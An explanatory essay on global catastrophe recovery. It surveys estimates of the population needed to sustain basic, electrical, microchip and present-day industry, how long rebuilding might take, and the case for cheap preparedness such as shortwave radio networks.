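The survivors of a catastrophe would produce less than the same number of people in a working economy, because their skills and equipment wouldn't match each other. Hanson argues that the value of almost everything used in production depends on what else is nearby. A nuclear engineer's skills, for example, may be worth millions in a rich country and nothing in a poor one. Output can therefore fall much further than the population. A factory that needs ten services, such as power, water and transport, would have all ten only 35% of the time (0.9^10) if each were independently available 90% of the time.

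Hanson's statistical evidence for this is weaker. He finds that deaths are more concentrated in the largest disasters than physical damage is, which he says may, but need not, reflect social collapse. The basic point still seems right, because a million randomly chosen survivors would include thousands of office workers and perhaps nobody who could make a ball bearing.

In 2010 the science-fiction writer Charles Stross estimated that maintaining present technology would take between 100 million and a billion people. The lower bound appears in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, which reprints part of his post. *How many people are needed to maintain current living standards?* gives the upper bound, roughly the combined population of North America, the European Union, Japan, Taiwan and China's industrial zones.

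Stross's main argument is that even a tiny field needs its own courses and instructors. A society that needs 500 people in one narrow field has to train about 20 a year to replace those who leave, and some extra to allow for dropouts and future teachers. Civil aviation alone might take half a million people. He also argues that modern goods are much more complex than they look. A ship's crew in the early 19th century could maintain the whole ship with the tools on board, but no crew could do that for an airliner.

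Training may also take longer as knowledge grows. Mesoudi modelled societies in which each generation has more to learn than the last, and found that progress eventually stops because learning takes up too much time (*Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, 2011). An engineer who starts work at 30 instead of 20 and retires at 65 works for 35 years instead of 45. If all engineers started that late, a society would have to train almost 30% more of them to keep the same number at work.

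However, Stross's range in his post "Insufficient Data" is an informed guess, because he doesn't count the essential fields. If there were 10,000, they would employ 5 million people at 500 per field, or half a million if 50 per field were enough. People could also cover two or three fields each, though less well.

In *A billion people would be plenty to sustain civilisation*, the economist John Quiggin, posting as John Q (2025), estimates the number from trade. In the later 20th century, the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, made nearly everything a modern economy needed, apart from some raw materials. Their combined population didn't reach a billion until 1980, so a billion people must have been enough for the technology of that time.

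Quiggin estimates that present technology requires 600 million people: 400 million Americans, 100 million people abroad who make their imports, and another 100 million who supply those workers. Using the actual US population of about 340 million would reduce the total to 540 million. A greater weakness is that he works from the value of trade, because a country could get 99% of its goods at home and still come to a halt without a few imported chemicals.

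Much lower estimates usually assume that someone else has supplied the equipment. *Design Limits on Large Space Stations* (2024) cites Jean-Marc Salotti's calculation that 110 people could run a self-sufficient settlement on another planet. His model compares the hours of work needed for survival with the hours the settlers have available, so the answer depends heavily on how productive their tools are. One of Farrell's readers thought that fewer than 1,000 people could keep an advanced society going, about as many as a small university needs. Another replied that modern countries have only two to four doctors per 1,000 people, so such a group would have no experienced specialists. One of Quiggin's readers suggested 500,000 to a million with good automation. That might be possible one day, but they would also have to be able to build and repair the automation.

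### What small and isolated countries have made

History provides better evidence than these guesses, though no modern industrial country has been completely cut off. Around 1900, Switzerland had 3.3 million people and exported turbines, generators and electric locomotives. Sweden had 5.1 million and made telephones and electric motors, partly from its own iron. Both imported coal and many other goods. But much of their population still farmed, and they exported far more machinery than they would have needed for themselves. A few million people could therefore probably have run an electrical industry alone.

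Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, was under international sanctions from 1965 to 1979, when it had roughly 4 to 7 million people. Its factories began making many goods it had previously imported, and manufacturing grew for most of the first decade. But South Africa kept supplying fuel and machinery and carried much of Rhodesia's trade, so the case shows how far a small country can replace imported consumer goods without showing whether it could also build the machines that make them.

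East Germany is the most useful case for microchips. It had about 17 million people, and Western export controls kept it from openly buying the best equipment. It still made its own copy of the Z80, the processor Collapse OS uses, and in 1988 it presented a memory chip that held a million bits. These chips cost many times the world price, and the country relied on smuggled Western machines and trade with the rest of the Soviet bloc. East Germany therefore shows that 17 million people can staff a chip industry, but not that they could also produce all the equipment and materials it needs.

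Much larger countries have failed to master all of present-day manufacturing on their own. The Soviet Union had over 280 million people and made nearly everything itself, but its chips remained years behind. China has 1.4 billion people, and three years after the United States tightened export controls in 2022, it was still trying to match ASML's best machines. China mainly lacked time rather than people, because it was trying to reproduce the work of thousands of specialist suppliers at once. Even a rich, well-fed country would struggle alone. *No Place to Hide?* finds that Australia, with about 27 million people, could withstand the widest range of catastrophes but would still need trade.

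### A range for each level

The ranges below are judgements based on these cases. They apply to people who have books and salvage, get enough to eat and live close enough to trade regularly.

| Level | People needed | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Basic industry | 20,000 to 500,000 | Number of trades a farm surplus can support |
| Electrical industry | 500,000 to 10 million | Switzerland and Sweden around 1900 |
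| Early microchips | 5 million to 100 million | East Germany, with help from its allies |
| Present-day manufacturing | 100 million to over 1 billion | Stross's and Quiggin's estimates |

A population of 20,000, the bottom of the first range, would include about 10,000 workers. If 80% farmed and a quarter of the rest worked in industry, there would be 500 industrial workers, enough for 25 trades with 20 people each. That would barely cover miners, charcoal burners, founders, smiths, machinists and a few chemical workers, with little margin for accidents. The lower figures for electrical industry and microchips assume small, simple products and heavy use of salvage. For present-day manufacturing, the upper half of the range seems more likely because so many of its suppliers have no substitute.

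The number of survivors worldwide matters less than the number in regular contact. If a pandemic killed 99% of people in every country, Great Britain would have about 670,000 of the 80 million survivors, which would be plenty for basic industry but barely enough for electrical industry. India would have nearly 15 million, possibly enough to make early microchips if they could travel and trade across the country. A pandemic that killed half of humanity would leave enough people for every level of industry, so any failure to recover would have other causes.

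### If the population kept falling

Survivors might not have enough children to replace themselves. In many countries women already have fewer than the roughly 2.1 children each that keep a population steady when few children die, and the preference for small families could outlast the economy that produced it. If women had 1.5 children each, India's 15 million survivors would become about 4 million after four generations, even without deaths from hunger or war. That is below the population range for making early microchips.

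Scarce contraceptives, the loss of pensions and the usefulness of children on farms would probably push birth rates up. Nearly all farming societies before the 19th century had high birth rates. But more children would die, so women would need to have an average of well over 2.1 children each to keep the population steady. A long population decline therefore seems possible but not the most likely outcome for survivors who return to farming.

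Low birth rates could become a greater problem for societies that recover well. If a region quickly regained medicine, schools and contraception, families might become small again long before the population had regrown. A few million people could sustain an electrical industry, but the region would need to grow its population or join other regions to support present-day manufacturing. Eighty million survivors would have to double nearly three times to reach Quiggin's figure of 600 million.

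The world's population may also be much smaller by the time a catastrophe happens. Quiggin cites projections by Dean Spears, co-author of *After the Spike*, in which the population halves every century after 2100 and reaches a billion in about 2400. A pandemic that killed 99% of people then would leave 10 million worldwide, fewer than would survive in India alone if it happened today.

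## How long recovery might take, and how likely it is

Nobody has observed a society rebuilding after a global collapse, so researchers start from how long industry took to develop the first time and adjust for what survivors would have that their ancestors lacked. Their estimates range from about a century to tens of thousands of years, partly because they consider different starting points and different levels of recovery. They also disagree about why industry appeared when it did.

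### Rodriguez's multipliers

The most detailed estimate is in the draft Rodriguez wrote between October 2019 and April 2020. She assumes that survivors have fallen back to foraging. Farming arose separately in many regions after the last ice age, so she expects it to return within years if the climate is suitable. The move from farming to industry is the slow step. It took roughly 10,000 years and happened only once.

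A single case says very little about how long the wait usually is. She therefore imagines re-running history many times, with the same chance of industrialising in every year:

chance of industry within t years = 1 − exp(−t/m)

Here *m* is the average wait. In her best case, half of all histories would have industrialised as early as ours did, and she sets *m* at 10,000 years. In her pessimistic case, Britain was lucky and only a tenth of histories would have industrialised that early, and she sets *m* at 90,000 years. If half of all histories industrialise within 10,000 years, *m* should be about 14,400, but this error is minor compared with the problems that follow.

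She then guesses how much faster or slower things would go the second time.

| Factor | Speed-up | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Resources and equipment | 0.5 to 1.5 | Depleted fuels and ores, but useful leftovers |
| Knowledge | 1.1 to 2 | Books and machines to copy |
| Population | 1.1 to 3 | Hygiene and simple medicine |
| Institutions and values | 5 to 10 | Property rights, markets, the scientific method |
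| Aversion to technology | 0.9 to 1 | Some survivors might blame technology for the disaster |
| All five multiplied | 2.7 to 90 | |
| Without institutions and values | 0.5 to 9 | |

A note in the draft describes the total as "adding up" the factors, but adding them gives about 9 to 18. Multiplying them gives 2.7 to 90, which matches her reported 3 to 90. Dividing 10,000 years by the product gives her best-case range of 100 to 3,700 years, and dividing 90,000 years by it gives her pessimistic range of 1,000 to 33,000 years.

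Most of the speed-up comes from institutions and values, the factor she calls very speculative. Without it, survivors might rebuild at half the original speed, and the best case becomes 1,100 to 18,000 years. But leaving it out is probably too pessimistic. Her main example is how much faster progress would have been in the Middle Ages if people had understood the scientific method, which a book can teach. Part of this factor arguably belongs under knowledge, where a speed-up of at most twofold looks low.

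The ranges also leave out luck, because she divides only the average wait. By her formula, 90% of histories would wait between 500 and 30,000 years, and dividing those figures by the speed-ups gives 6 to 11,000 years. Nobody could get from foraging to steam engines in six years. The formula fails at the short end because it covers only the wait for a lucky event and leaves out the time needed to do the rebuilding.

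Her estimates measure the time to the start of the British industrial revolution, so they cover only the recovery of basic industry. Including the time to reach present-day technology would hardly change an estimate of 10,000 years but would roughly triple an estimate of 100 years.

In a later interview, *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), Rodriguez gave a shorter best guess of a couple of thousand years at the longest. She found that people who came across an unfamiliar technology, such as guns, mostly worked out how to make it fairly quickly. The one clear failure she could recall was a Cold War missile design that spies stole but their country couldn't reproduce.

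### From years to odds

To turn these times into a probability, Rodriguez asks whether survivors would recover before an asteroid, a supervolcano or some other natural disaster killed everyone. She doesn't print a formula, but this one reproduces her results:

chance of recovery = M / (M + T)

*T* is the average time to recovery and *M* is the average time to natural extinction. For *M* she relies on Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, who estimated the risk of natural extinction from how long humans have already lasted. Our species' record implies that this risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year, and the longer record of the genus *Homo* suggests that it is below 1 in 870,000.

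The first two rows below are her results. The last applies the formula to her pessimistic case without the institutions factor.

| Time to recovery | Risk of 1 in 870,000 a year | Risk of 1 in 14,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 3,700 years | 99.6 to 99.99% | 81 to 99% |
| 1,000 to 33,000 years | 97 to 99.9% | 32 to 93% |
| 10,000 to 165,000 years | 84 to 99% | 8 to 58% |

Her main estimate of 97 to 99.99% uses the lower risk. The right-hand column is closer to a worst case than a forecast, because 1 in 14,000 is an upper limit.

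A more serious weakness is that the formula assumes survivors always recover if they have long enough. If there is a 10% chance that something blocks recovery for good, the chance of recovery can't exceed 90%, however rare asteroid impacts are. The 97% therefore mainly reflects the risk of natural disasters and doesn't measure how hard it is to rebuild industry.

The extreme global warming that made her less confident by 2022 could be a block of this kind. It could last for hundreds of thousands of years, and her assumption that farming would return within years might then be wrong. She also worries about a trap in which farmers grow barely enough to live on. They can't risk part of a harvest on a new method, so yields never improve and few people are free to do other work.

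### Jehn's three stages

Jehn estimates that going from foraging to a modern developed country would take about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. He adds the lengths of three stages, estimating each from a proxy, or stand-in measurement.

| Stage | Typical time | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging to early farming | 2,000 years, perhaps 500 | Population declines in radiocarbon records |
| Early farming to a pre-industrial state | 2,500 years | Growth of social complexity in 23 regions |
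| Pre-industrial state to today | 500 years | Share of workers in farming since 1300 |

The first proxy comes from Riris and colleagues (2024), who used the number of dated archaeological remains to track population over 30,000 years. Most declines lasted 100 to 500 years, and the longest lasted 2,000. Jehn treats the end of a decline as a move to a higher level of organisation. This is a loose proxy, since a population can regrow without inventing anything. A review by Zeder (2011) gives him some separate support. It found that farming in the Near East took about 2,000 years to go from first attempts to an established way of life.

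For the second stage he uses Wand and Hoyer (2024), who analysed a large historical database called Seshat. Complexity in a region typically grew slowly at first, then quickly, and levelled off after about 2,500 years. The data mostly describe the size and organisation of states, so a literate group of survivors might regain the technology much sooner.

The last stage has the most direct evidence. In the countries that industrialised first, the share of people working in farming began to fall around 1500. About 300 years of slow change followed, then 200 of rapid change.

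All three figures measure how long a change took once it began, not how long people waited for it to begin. Humans foraged for most of 200,000 years before anyone farmed. Jehn accepts this limitation and gives each stage different odds. He thinks a return to pre-industrial life is likely because unconnected societies in China, Europe and the Americas all got that far. He doubts that people would take up farming again unless the climate favoured it, and he is unsure about industrialisation because it happened independently only once.

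### Was industry a lucky accident?

The philosopher Karim Jebari built an argument on that contrast in a conference talk, *Civilization re-emerging after a catastrophic collapse* (Jebari, 2019). He used ideas from cultural evolution to ask whether a catastrophe that spared many people could still ruin humanity's long-term prospects. According to a post of the same name that summarises his argument (MichaelA, 2020), many societies took up farming independently but only one industrialised, even though China and Bengal seem to have had most of the usual ingredients. Jebari concluded that industry may have been a "lucky shot", which survivors would have little reason to expect again.

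MichaelA replies that Britain may simply have been first. Farming spread slowly enough for other regions to invent it themselves, but steam engines reached the rest of the world within decades, so we can't tell whether other regions would have industrialized on their own. Rodriguez makes the same point. Another reply to the post notes that industry came only about 10,000 years after farming, while farming took far longer to appear, so industry may have been the easier step. But many more people were alive in each century after farming began, so the comparison is weaker if we count people instead of years.

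Past societies that came close to industrializing don't settle how likely recovery is. Under China's Northern Song dynasty (960–1127), for example, people used blast furnaces and water-powered textile machinery, and the number of registered households nearly tripled in 120 years, but growth then stalled. Optimists can attribute this to bad luck, and pessimists to the lack of some rare ingredient.

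Survivors' prospects depend on what that ingredient was. David Manheim, in a comment on MichaelA's post, thinks it was the awareness that progress was possible. Survivors would have that unless almost all knowledge was lost. Other explanations give less reason for optimism. One that Rodriguez describes is that British employers built machines because coal was cheap and wages were high. Even if survivors knew how an engine works, it wouldn't be worth building if labour cost less. A pandemic might make machines more worthwhile, since it would leave few workers and plenty of scrap metal. Some historians trace Britain's high wages partly to the Black Death, although Gregory Clark found that its economic effects faded within a century.

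A reader of Jehn's post recommends Haydn Belfield's chapter "Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk", in *How Worlds Collapse* (2023), for more on whether used-up coal and metal would prevent a second industrial revolution. Rodriguez wrote her draft under Dartnell's supervision and says that it draws heavily on conversations with him and Belfield, so agreement among the three is weaker evidence than if they had worked independently.

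### Countries that caught up quickly

One reader of Rodriguez's draft thought that re-running history was the wrong approach and that developing countries which caught up with richer ones were a better guide. These countries knew what they were trying to build, as survivors would, and they moved very fast:

- China cut the share of its workers in farming from about 80% to 25% in 50 years, according to Jehn. The Soviet Union supplied about 150 major industrial projects in the 1950s, and foreign companies later brought machinery, investment and customers.
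- Japan's Meiji government took power in 1868. British engineers helped it open a railway in 1872, and its large steelworks at Yawata started up in 1901 with German equipment.
- West Germany's industrial output passed its 1936 level by about 1950. Most of its machines had survived the bombing, and it received American aid.
- In Hiroshima, trains were running again about two days after the atomic bomb, Rodriguez told Wiblin, and surviving homes had power within about a month. The rest of Japan was there to help.

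Germany and Hiroshima are cases of repair, because most of the skilled people were alive and there were working suppliers a train ride away. Both cases are a reasonable guide to recovery from a pandemic or power failure that leaves some regions running, but a poor one if industry has stopped everywhere.

Japan before 1868 comes closer to what survivors would face. The Saga domain, a semi-independent territory, wanted iron cannon but had no foreign founders to teach it. Its craftsmen built a furnace from a Dutch manual in 1850 and succeeded in casting cannon only after repeated failures. In 1857 the engineer Ōshima Takatō, also working from Dutch writings, built a Western-style blast furnace near Kamaishi. So a society with good metalworkers, a strong government and the right manual could adopt an unfamiliar process within years. Yet a full steel industry came more than 40 years later and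 depended on imported machines. Even then, the Yawata steelworks ran so badly that it had to shut down for about two years.

Jehn expects recovery to take closer to 500 years than 50 because no industrial country would be left to help. This estimate is probably too pessimistic for survivors who keep their books and lathes, since those are much of what foreign helpers brought in the past. The argument is more convincing for present-day manufacturing, where the help consisted of thousands of specialised suppliers.

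### Which disagreements are real

The main estimates look less contradictory when their start and end points are side by side.

| Estimate | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rodriguez, best case | Foraging, with farming soon regained | Basic industry | 100 to 3,700 |
| Rodriguez, pessimistic case | The same | Basic industry | 1,000 to 33,000 |
| Jehn, all stages | Foraging | Present-day manufacturing | 3,400 to 8,500 |
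| Jehn, last stage | Pre-industrial state | Present-day manufacturing | About 500 |
| A reader of Rodriguez's draft | Foraging | Industrial society | About 200 |

The difference between 5,000 years and 500 comes entirely from where survivors start. People who still farm and read have already passed the first of Jehn's stages and much of the second. China's 50 years also reflects its starting point, since the country began with a state, schools and foreign suppliers.

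The estimates would differ even if everyone agreed on the starting point. Before any speed-up, Rodriguez allows 10,000 years from farming to industry, while the last two of Jehn's stages total 3,000 years and extend beyond that point. Rodriguez includes the millennia when farming villages hardly changed, which Jehn leaves out by counting only periods of growth. Which approach is right depends on whether the villages changed so little because they lacked ideas that survivors would already have.

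One reader expects recovery to take 200 years, with 100 to reach something like ancient Athens and another 100 to build what the old books and ruins describe, because inventing things took up most of the time historically. Another reader objects that costlier fuel and minerals might do more than delay growth. If output never grew faster than population, people would stay poor indefinitely. The two readers disagree about how strongly knowledge can make up for scarce resources, and more careful definitions won't resolve that.

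Present-day manufacturing probably needs hundreds of millions of people, so population growth also limits how soon it could recover. In the interview, Rodriguez calculates that a population could grow tenfold in about 100 years at the 1960s rate of 2.2% a year, or in about 240 years at the pace of farming societies. The slower pace implies growth of almost 1% a year, which farmers settling new land have managed, but the world's long-run average before 1700 was below 0.1%. Growing from 80 million survivors to 600 million people would take about 90 years at 2.2% and 2,000 years at 0.1%.

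### A thousand simulated years

The thousand-year simulation by Blanco and colleagues follows two quantities, technology (*T*) and resources (*R*). In each active year:

T increases by r

R decreases by d

Society collapses when *R* reaches zero. Wars and other shocks can also cause a collapse in any year, with probability *h*. A collapse multiplies *T* by the share of technology that survives and sets *R* to zero. Nothing happens during a fixed delay, and then *R* returns to a set fraction of its original value. The main result is the duty cycle, the share of the 1,000 years in which society is active.

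In the "Ouroboros" scenario, for example, society starts with 800 units of resources and uses 1.3 a year, so it collapses after 615 years. After 70 years it recovers with 35% of the original stock, then collapses again 215 years later. It recovers after another 70 years and stays active until the simulation ends. Society is active for about 860 of the 1,000 years, close to the average duty cycle of 0.87 that the paper reports. Technology nearly doubles before the first collapse, which destroys 40% of it. Regaining that loss would take more than 500 years of growth, but society collapses again before then and ends the millennium with slightly less technology than it had at the start.

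Across ten scenarios, with 200 runs of each, duty cycles range from 0.38 to 1. The settings are assumptions chosen to fit each scenario's story. For example, societies ruled by a few people mostly get longer delays than those ruled by one. When such a society recovers slowly in the model, the result reflects those assumed delays.

When the researchers varied one setting at a time, the recovery fraction and the rate of resource use had the largest effects in every scenario that collapsed except "Sword of Damocles", where a 0.5% yearly chance of disaster mattered more. Some of the sharp changes depend on when the simulation stops. Under the model's rules, raising the recovery fraction in Ouroboros from 0.15 to 0.2 cuts the number of collapses from three to two only because the third moves from about year 939 to year 1,001, after the simulation ends.

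Blanco and colleagues interpret the recovery fraction partly as preserved knowledge, and suggest raising it with seed vaults and "recovery kits" like Dartnell's book. In their equations, however, the fraction restores only resources. The share of technology that survives a collapse would represent knowledge better, but they left it out of their sensitivity test because its effect is negligible. Technology never influences resources in this model, so preserving knowledge cannot change when a society runs out of them. The simulation is a fair illustration of why using resources slowly could help, but it gives no evidence about the value of archives.

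### When recovery isn't the end

A society that regains modern technology also regains the ability to destroy itself. If its chance of getting through that dangerous period to lasting safety is *p*, and its chance of recovering after each failure is *c*, then its chance of succeeding eventually is:

p / (1 − c(1 − p))

If *c* is 97%, the bottom of Rodriguez's headline range, and *p* is 50%, the answer is 97%. Lowering *p* to 10% reduces the answer to 79%, and also lowering *c* to 80% reduces it to 36%. Being able to try again is therefore very valuable, but only if recovery stays likely.

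Rodriguez worries that humanity might repeat this cycle until a natural disaster ended it. She thinks that would take many cycles, and her figures support this. If each recovery took 2,000 years and the risk of extinction from a natural disaster was 1 in 870,000 a year, humanity would have about a 79% chance of avoiding such an extinction through 100 recoveries.

Running out of good resources could matter much sooner. The formula above keeps *p* and *c* constant, but the fruit-picking argument from the first section implies that each attempt is harder than the last. Suppose the dangerous period lasts 150 years, with a 0.3% chance of collapse each year. Society then has a 64% chance of getting through (0.997^150). If scarcer resources double the period with each new attempt, the chance falls to 41%, 16% and 3% on the next three attempts.

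The doubling is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the real figure. Metals that people can melt down and reuse would keep it low, while burnt coal and scattered phosphorus would raise it. Blanco and colleagues instead assume that societies recover the same share of the original stock after every collapse. Survivors of a second collapse would also have less to salvage if it came before people had rebuilt much. These differences matter little when planning for a single collapse, but they largely determine whether people could survive a long series of them.

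### A survey, and the case for preparing

*Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) reports a poll from a 2018 effective altruism conference in San Francisco. After hearing a presentation, the audience estimated how much a worldwide loss of industry would reduce humanity's long-term potential. The average answer was 16%. Anders Sandberg's own estimate averaged 7%.

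The 16% depends heavily on how the researchers converted the answers to numbers. People chose from four ranges, and half of them picked the highest, 10 to 100%, which the researchers counted as 30%. Those answers contribute 15 of the 16 percentage points. If everyone who picked that range had meant 10%, the average would have been about 6%, and if they had all meant 100%, about 51%. The audience was also self-selected and had just listened to a talk on the subject.

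The survey's 16% is a loss of long-term potential, which is different from a failure to recover. It can therefore be consistent with Rodriguez's 97% or better, even though the survey's scenario is milder and begins with nearly everyone alive. A society could regain all its technology and still lose long-term potential if the trauma left it with a brutal world government, or with worse values that then became permanent. Denkenberger and colleagues mention both possibilities, along with exhausted fuels, an unstable climate and lost information. The survey doesn't break down the 16%, so nobody can tell how much of it is doubt about recovery itself.

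The paper also proposes a preparation plan costing about $30 million. Around $5 million would pay for 10 powerful shortwave radio stations and 4,000 receivers, all with backup power and disconnected from the grid. About 80% of the world's people would then live within a day's walk or ride of a receiver connected to a laptop and printer, which could print instructions. The rest would fund government plans and tests in which untrained people try to follow instructions for tasks such as making water safe, building hand tools and converting a car for oxen to pull.

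The benefit of this plan is very uncertain. The survey implies that it would remove about 40% of the long-term loss, but Sandberg's estimate is 3%. The yearly chance of a worldwide loss of industry is 0.3% in one version of the model and 0.09% in the other, which means 26% or 9% over a century.

To judge whether the plan is worth funding, the paper compares it with research on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do all human tasks), assuming such research already receives $3 billion. The survey-based version gives an 88% chance that even the last dollar spent on the plan does more good than another dollar spent on that research, while Sandberg's version gives a 50% chance. Both versions give at least a 99% chance for the first dollars spent on the plan.

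That near-certainty depends heavily on the assumption that the value of an extra dollar halves each time total spending doubles. Denkenberger and colleagues count less than $100,000 of direct spending so far, so under this assumption the next dollar is about 300 times as valuable as the thirty-millionth. Several of them also work for ALLFED, the organisation that had done nearly all of this work, and their figures for AI date from 2021. The comparison is too fragile to rank the two causes, but the cheapest steps can be justified without it. These include collecting instructions for hand tools and giving them to governments and to people who keep an unplugged shortwave radio.
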